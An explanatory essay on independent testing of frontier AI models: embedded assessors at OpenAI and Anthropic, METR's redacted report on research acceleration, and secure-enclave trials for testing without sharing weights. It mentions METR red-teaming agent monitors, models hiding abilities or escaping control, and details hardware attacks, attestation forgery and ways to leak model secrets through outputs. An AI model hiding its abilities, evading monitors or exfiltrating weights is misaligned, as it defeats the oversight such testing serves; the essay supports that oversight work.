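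In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say the scheme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which will probably deter anyone with a complaint. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

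*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for a security flaw that an attacker could use. Huawei's reviewers also held back the details of one serious flaw, but the timing of disclosure depended on the state's interest in protecting its networks. An AI company that controls the timing could delay bad news until after a release.

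### METR's report on faster research

One of METR's reports on Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much a reader can learn from a tester with deep access. It examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, progress could become too fast for people to manage safely.

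METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated, with much uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from AI's contribution to the research.

Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR lists the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but says it cannot clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what they cover. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October.

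Readers can check part of the result by comparing the benchmark scores of Anthropic's released models over time. Mowshowitz reports that progress on one public index has also roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. But readers cannot check how fast unreleased models are improving or how much of the acceleration AI caused. More computers or staff could also speed up research, and separating those causes requires internal records.

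METR says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Other experts might therefore have read the evidence differently, so the redactions matter more than they would if METR had only copied a number from a ledger. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries more generally that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies' claims about AI risk, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

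The chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information (White, 2026). White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off the company is still assessing. White also said that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. This is some evidence that METR did not badly misread the data, though a company may have little reason to dispute a public finding that its research is speeding up.

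Nobody outside METR and Anthropic appears to have seen all the evidence for this report, whereas a carbon regulator can demand the verifier's file.

### Whether an embedded tester can disagree

On the same day, METR also published a criticism of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The private version, which METR had read, was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a statement that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

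In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR knew that the public wording left out part of the company's own uncertainty only because it had seen the private version.

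METR had already criticized Anthropic in May, when it found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions (METR, 2026). Anthropic still gave METR more access five months later. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents at Anthropic, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from the research group Redwood. METR reported publicly that they had found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

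So an embedded tester can publish unwelcome findings and keep its access. There is weaker evidence that it could do so with findings that would seriously hurt the company. METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low, and nobody knows how Anthropic would react if METR reported that a profitable model was too dangerous to release.

### A tester inside two rival companies

METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete closely, so its staff could unintentionally carry knowledge of a training method from one to the other. According to Stan, both companies feared that embedded reviewers might take secrets to rivals, and the ideas under discussion included having the companies' staff watch the reviewers and banning anyone from working at two companies at once.

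METR could easily comply with a ban on individuals testing more than one company by sending different people to each. Extending the ban to whole organisations would be much more disruptive because so few can do the work, and it would remove a shared tester's one advantage, the ability to compare companies. METR already restricts access to information using six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits it to a small group (METR, 2026). No accreditation body checks whether these restrictions work.

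Attackers have also targeted METR's computers. In March they stole a key to its account for publicly available models and used $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR for free. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that nobody noticed for weeks. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

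METR deserves credit for publishing this, since most testing firms would have kept quiet. Unlike firms that assess defence contractors, METR has not had to pass a government test of its network. Using the companies' own laptops reduces the danger, because the most sensitive files can stay on systems the companies control and nobody has to give METR a copy of the model weights.

### Government institutes

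Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tested models from several companies before release. Taxpayers fund both institutes, so neither depends on fees from developers. But they have relied on voluntary agreements for access to closed models, and a company that disliked their findings could give them less access next time.

Some outside testers' employees undergo far less vetting than staff at Huawei's evaluation centre. The British institute's job advertisements have required the government's baseline check, which covers identity, employment history and criminal record, and a higher clearance for some posts. CAISI is part of NIST, so its employees undergo a federal background investigation, but only those who handle classified information need a security clearance. A CAISI employee who leaks a company's secrets can go to prison under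 the Trade Secrets Act, whereas a METR employee would mainly face a claim for breach of contract or trade secret theft.

Both institutes have worked with open-weight models, but neither seems to have announced receiving the weights of a closed frontier model from a company. Developers have generally let the institutes query closed models on the developers' own computers, sometimes in versions with fewer safeguards. There is therefore no public record of how well a government institute protects such weights.

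### The companies' case for limits

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the companies' side. The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It accepts that outsiders can check a company's work, try methods of their own and supply expertise that the company lacks, for example on biological weapons. But it argues that outside assessment should complement internal work and cannot replace it, for several reasons:

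- Internal teams know their models and how they built them far better than a visitor can.
- Few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments.
- Testers use different methods because no technical standards exist, so their results are hard to compare.
- Repeating a company's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and may require techniques or infrastructure that the company cannot safely share.

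The forum wrote this a year before the embedded schemes began, but the reasons still apply. Qualified testers are scarce, though partly because the companies limit access to frontier models, which people mostly need in order to learn how to evaluate them. The lack of standards is also a reason to let testers publish more evidence, because readers cannot assume that a tester followed an agreed method.

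The forum's members mostly want to decide for themselves when to call in outsiders and how much to show them. A developer knows best which tests would be informative, but it also knows best which would be embarrassing, and it could use this discretion to avoid them.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic likens the METR team to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. Both have desks on site, see internal documents and talk to staff every day. Their powers are very different:

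| | Resident bank examiner | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Federal law | An agreement with Anthropic |
| Who can end it | The regulator | Anthropic |
| What happens after a bad finding | The regulator can give orders, impose fines and remove managers | METR can publish it |
| Who reads the findings | The regulator and the bank | Everyone, apart from the redacted parts |

An American national bank must admit examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, who may look into all its affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank pays for this through compulsory fees but cannot dismiss an examiner. It could switch from a national charter to a state one, but other regulators would then examine it.

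Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with a close personal tie to a client would normally have to step aside.

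Gyges is right about authority but goes too far in dismissing METR altogether. The public learned from METR that Anthropic's August report had understated the company's uncertainty. Bank customers rarely learn anything comparable, because regulators keep examination reports confidential. That secrecy is easier to accept in banking because an official who can act has read the whole report, whereas no such official has necessarily seen the METR evidence that Anthropic redacts.

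Statutory powers would not solve the problem of testers' close ties to the companies they test. Resident bank examiners also spend years among the people they supervise, and US regulators rotate the examiners who lead the work at large banks partly for that reason. The regulators can do this because they employ many examiners. METR has six people at Anthropic and would struggle to find six more with the same skills and fewer friends in the industry.

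## Technical trials of testing a model without handing over its weights

In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of its language model LLaMA. The complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists this as an accidental exposure. A developer that sends out its weights relies on every person and computer that handles the copy to keep it secure, and cannot recall the weights once they are public.

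METR's staff avoid this problem at Anthropic by working on the company's systems. Engineers are also trying technical methods that let a tester study a model's internals without holding a copy of it, and some hide the tests from the developer too.

### Which tests need more than outputs

The argument for deeper access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues. Testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so the results depend on which ones they think of. Black-box methods had also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers.

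*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turned the argument into three access levels (ALs). These describe what a tester receives, whereas the assurance levels Brundage and colleagues proposed the same month describe how much an audit can establish. The table lists common questions and the access needed to answer them.

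| What the tester wants to know | What the tester needs | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model give dangerous help? | Outputs, ideally from a version without trained refusals, and the model's written reasoning | AL1 |
| How likely is a rare harmful answer? | Log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word | AL2 |
| How dangerous could someone make the model by retraining it? | Fine-tuning, which is further training on the tester's own data | AL2 |
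| Is the model hiding an ability? | Activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while answering | AL3 |
| Which small changes would defeat its safeguards? | Gradients, which show how a change in each number would affect the answer | AL3 |

Log-probabilities can save testers a great deal of work. If a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who sees only outputs needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, the tester can calculate the probability of a particular wording of that answer from a single run, by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words.

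A tester can run every test in the table without receiving a copy of the weights. The tester only needs a computer that runs the model and returns the right numbers.

Charnock and colleagues thought in January 2026 that developers could already offer AL2 safely. They knew of no outside tester who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, though OpenAI has since agreed to let Goodfire study its models' internals during training. They also matched the levels to the EU's Code of Practice, with AL1 as the minimum for a frontier model. The code does not define appropriate access that precisely, so this is their own interpretation.

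### What each kind of access exposes

RUSI's report uses the same three levels but asks what could go wrong at each. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and Google supported the project. Hurel and colleagues rate the risks of each kind of access as high, medium or low:

- **Asking questions** carries a medium risk of model theft, because someone could train a copycat model on the answers.
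- **Reading the internals** carries a high risk of theft, since it can include reading the weights.
- **Changing the internals** carries a high risk of sabotage, such as planting a backdoor or removing safeguards.
- **Seeing the training data and methods** carries a high risk of what they call capability reconstruction, which means learning enough about how a developer built its model to build a similar one.

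The ratings are expert judgements, and the report calls them indicative. Its distinction between theft and reconstruction is useful because a measure that stops someone from copying the weights may do nothing to protect the training method. The report's version of AL3 also includes full access to the weights. Charnock and colleagues list activations, gradients and fine-tuning at that level, which a developer can provide without handing over the weights.

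### Working on the company's premises

Suppose a tester has written 500 secret questions about dangerous viruses and suspects that a model is hiding its ability to answer them. The tester wants to record the model's activations as it replies and look for a pattern that distinguishes hidden ability from a real lack of it.

In the oldest method, the tester goes to the developer's office. The developer checks the tester's background and creates an account that opens only the necessary files and expires automatically. The tester loads the questions onto the developer's computer, runs the test, and leaves with notes that the developer has reviewed. Charnock and colleagues also suggest escorts and special rooms for reading documents, much like the arrangements for auditors of classified contracts.

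A tester on site can follow up a strange result at once and ask an engineer about it. But the 500 questions are on the developer's computers, where they could end up in the next model's training data, even by accident. The tester also has to trust the developer about which model is running, and will remember any design details they see.

### Sending code through an interface

The tester can also work remotely through an interface that the developer has built. The developer publishes a list of permitted operations, such as "run this prompt and return the activations from layer 20". The tester writes a program using those operations, tries it on a public model and submits it. The developer's computers check that the program uses only permitted operations, run it on the secret model and send back the results.

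Once the interface exists, the developer can serve many testers without hosting each of them on site. According to Charnock and colleagues, developers have already offered parts of such an interface by letting some outsiders fine-tune models, adjust how models sample words, or see log-probabilities.

The tester has to trust the developer even more than in on-site testing, because the developer receives the questions and the program and could run a different model or change the results. For most purposes, the developer's fear of being caught may be enough protection. But it does not prevent accidental leaks of the questions, and it would not satisfy a government that wanted to test a model with classified material.

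### Confidential computing step by step

Confidential computing can hide the weights from the tester and the test questions from the developer. Both go into an enclave, a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Some mathematical methods can compute on data without decrypting it, but Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that these are not yet practical for large models. The weights therefore have to be decrypted somewhere, and an enclave limits who can see them there.

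A complete system would combine the procedure in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) with the output controls proposed in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*:

1. The developer computes a hash of the weights, which serves as their fingerprint, and gives it to the tester.
2. The developer and the tester exchange the code they want to run, and each approves the other's. If part of the code is secret, its owner can hide that part, and software checks that it uses only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
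3. One of them starts the enclave. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its hash. The processor then signs the list of hashes with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. This signed list is the attestation.
4. Both parties check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they approved. They can get the expected values by building the software from its public source code, which is the check that Huawei's reviewers struggled to complete. Each also supplies a random number for the attestation to include, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
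5. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the tester sends in the encrypted questions. The approved code computes the hash of the weights and compares it with the one from step 1.
6. The code runs the test. An output filter releases only results of the agreed kind and size, with a signed record of which weights, questions and software produced them.
7. The enclave erases its contents and shuts down.

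The party that starts the enclave can switch it off but gets no other special power. Both sides still have to trust several things:

| | What the developer must trust | What the tester must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | They have kept their signing keys secret, and the chips work as described | The same |
| Whoever houses the machine | They will not attack the hardware | The same |
| Code in the enclave | The tester's code and the filter will not let secrets out | The developer's code will not copy the questions or change the answers |
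| Events outside the enclave | The tester will use the results as agreed | The public gets the same model that the tester examined |

The last item is hard to check from inside an enclave because the fingerprint proves only which file the tester examined. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing signed test results in a public register so users can check whether the model they are using passed. Its prototype tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, on Amazon's cloud. The register would help only if the model that answers the public also had an attestation, which would require developers to run their main service on protected hardware.

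### Google's double-blind trial

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use. In the first pilot, in 2024, the British AI institute and Anthropic used PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, to run GPT-2 on only five rows of a public biology dataset inside a secure enclave. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and anyone can download it, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

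In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reported that outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, without seeing its weights and without showing Google their questions. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, used questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from MLCommons, an industry group that writes AI benchmarks. MLCommons had held these questions in reserve and never run them through any model. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test on harmful content in a Singaporean context.

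Trask and colleagues, who include staff from Google, OpenMined and AVERI, are open about the shortcuts:

- Gemini relies on proprietary Google code that would have taken too long to replace, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of it, and the software could not check all of it against the list of permitted operations. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code to confirm the hashes.
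- Google's own service signed and verified the attestation.

The machine was also in Google's cloud. Enclaves are designed to guard against an untrustworthy machine owner, and Trask and colleagues argue that the owner would have to collude with the chip maker to spy on users. But here the owner was also the developer who wasn't meant to see the questions, so it had more reason to try than an ordinary cloud company. Google's weights never left its own infrastructure, so the trial provides little evidence on whether a developer would put its weights in an enclave on someone else's premises. It does show that a large company's lawyers, engineers and security staff can agree to such a test. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now cause more delay than the computing.

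This was an unusually private black-box test, in which the testers only sent prompts and read the replies. It ran on a single H100 chip, while the largest models need many chips working together.

### Pour Demain's trial on a larger model

A trial by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, had the opposite strengths. It was run by Alejandro Tlaie, who had earlier examined how to protect such tests in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025). The trial used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the British AI institute, to read the activations of GLM-5.1 inside an enclave. The model has about 744 billion weights and ran on eight H200 chips. Because those weights are public, the trial tested whether the method is practical but did not protect a real secret.

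The detailed results come from *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), a post by Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclave and sells the technology. Reading activations took 33.4% longer on GLM-5.1 with the protection on than with it off. A test that needed 15 days on ordinary hardware would take 20. The post also gives full timings for what appears to be a second model, which it does not name:

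| Way of running the model | Protection off | Protection on | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, fast mode | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Slow mode, without the tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Slow mode, with the tool reading activations | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The slow mode accounts for most of the extra time. For each word the model produces, the computer's main processor sends the AI chip hundreds of instructions. In fast mode, the software records those instructions once, and the chip replays the recording for each word. The tool has to copy out numbers partway through, which can't be done during a replay, so it needs the slow mode, in which the processor sends every instruction separately. The protection encrypts the link between the processor and the chip, which adds a small delay to each message, and the slow mode needs far more messages.

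The timings also show that encryption causes the smaller part of the slowdown. Switching from fast mode to reading activations made the unnamed model about 3.5 times slower without encryption, and adding encryption raised that to 4.9 times. A tester who uses this tool on site would therefore still face most of the slowdown. McCann-Sayles and Verma think the tool could leave most layers in fast mode and slow down only those it reads, but nobody has built that version yet.

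OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the programme for a November event in Brussels, puts the overhead at only 5–7% for a model of the same size. This matches Tinfoil's 6.7% for running GLM-5.1 in fast mode. That mode is enough for black-box tests but not for reading activations. The two figures are not independent, because Tlaie did the research at Pour Demain and then joined OpenMined. The event also included a proposal for a European pilot, and officials from the EU's AI Office were on the panel.

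Nobody appears to have published a trial of white-box testing on a secret model in an enclave, which a developer would want to see when deciding whether to allow such tests. Google's trial protected real secrets but tested only outputs, and Pour Demain's involved access to the internals of a model that anyone can download.

### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They put a home-made device costing less than $1,000 between a server's memory and its processor and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The processor always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, so they could recognise repeated values and use them to work out the key that an Intel server uses to sign attestations. Trask and colleagues' claim that a cloud company could not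 recover an enclave's data even by physically inspecting the memory is therefore too strong.

Someone with that key can forge an attestation and persuade a tester that an unprotected machine is an enclave. Google's trial used the same Intel technology. The attacker must be able to open the server and control its software, which rules out most hackers but not the company that owns the machine. Intel and AMD say their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind.

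The location of the machine therefore matters. A developer hosting it could attack it to read the questions, while a tester hosting it could attack it to steal the weights, which would do far more damage. A third party could house it, but both sides would then depend on that party's guards. Developers will probably insist on their own data centres, at least at first, where the tester could ask for cameras and seals on the server.

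ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, concluded in October 2025 that confidential computing has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but is worth adding to other defences. A few months earlier, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that secure hardware for outside evaluations was one to four years away and might need new chips. The 2026 trials show that today's chips are fast enough, but their security against a determined owner is still the weak point.

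### What an output limit protects

Even a perfect enclave has to let some results out, and a dishonest tester could hide pieces of the weights among them. The simplest defence is to limit the size of the output. At one byte per parameter, a model with 744 billion parameters fills 744 gigabytes. If the filter lets out 10 megabytes a day, a full copy would take

744,000 ÷ 10 = 74,400 days, or about 204 years.

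In the 20 business days that the Code of Practice suggests for most evaluations, a tester could copy out 200 megabytes, less than 0.03% of the weights file. Even if the tester compressed the model to half a byte per parameter, copying it would take 102 years, and by then the weights would be worthless.

The limit also restricts honest testers. If a model's layers are 6,000 numbers wide and each number takes two bytes, the activations for one word at one layer fill 12 kilobytes, so the daily limit covers only about 830 words. The tester with the 500 virus questions would have to do the analysis inside the enclave and take out only the scores.

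Answers to queries can easily reveal secrets smaller than the full weights, such as the width of a model's layers, which helps a competitor work out the model's size and design. A language model chooses each word by multiplying a list of d numbers, where d is the width, by a large fixed table. This gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. There may be 100,000 scores, but they all depend on the same d numbers. Anyone who collects the full list of scores for slightly more than d prompts can therefore find d by calculating how many of those lists are independent. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method to find the width of commercial models through their ordinary interfaces.

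For a model 5,000 numbers wide, the calculation needs a grid of about 5,000 by 5,000 scores. At four bytes each, that is 100 megabytes, or ten days' output. If testers were allowed to run the calculation inside the enclave, they could export just the answer, which is a single number. They could also find the model's width by exporting even one full list of activations and counting its entries.

Some facts about a model leak before any output leaves the test environment. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that the size of the weights file can be sensitive. A tester who knows that the model runs on eight H200 chips, which hold 1,128 gigabytes between them, has an upper bound on that size.

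Training methods take up even less space. A valuable trick for training a model might fill one paragraph, and ten megabytes holds more than 3,000 pages of plain text. Allowing only yes-or-no answers would help less than it seems, because ten such answers can identify one value among 1,024. A tester can also memorize a paragraph, which no filter will catch. The limit of ten megabytes a day also lets out more than a million words of the model's own answers, which a competitor could use to train a copycat model.

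Protecting these secrets requires control over what the tester sees and over the kind and amount of results that come out. A developer can keep training documents out of the enclave, because no test of the model itself requires them. The filter can block raw activations and round scores to two digits, which leaves little room for hidden data. But software cannot always distinguish a legitimate finding from a design secret, so a person may have to read unusual results before they are released. A reviewer who works for the developer would reveal to it what the tester was looking for, while one who works for neither side would be another outsider whom both have to trust with their secrets.
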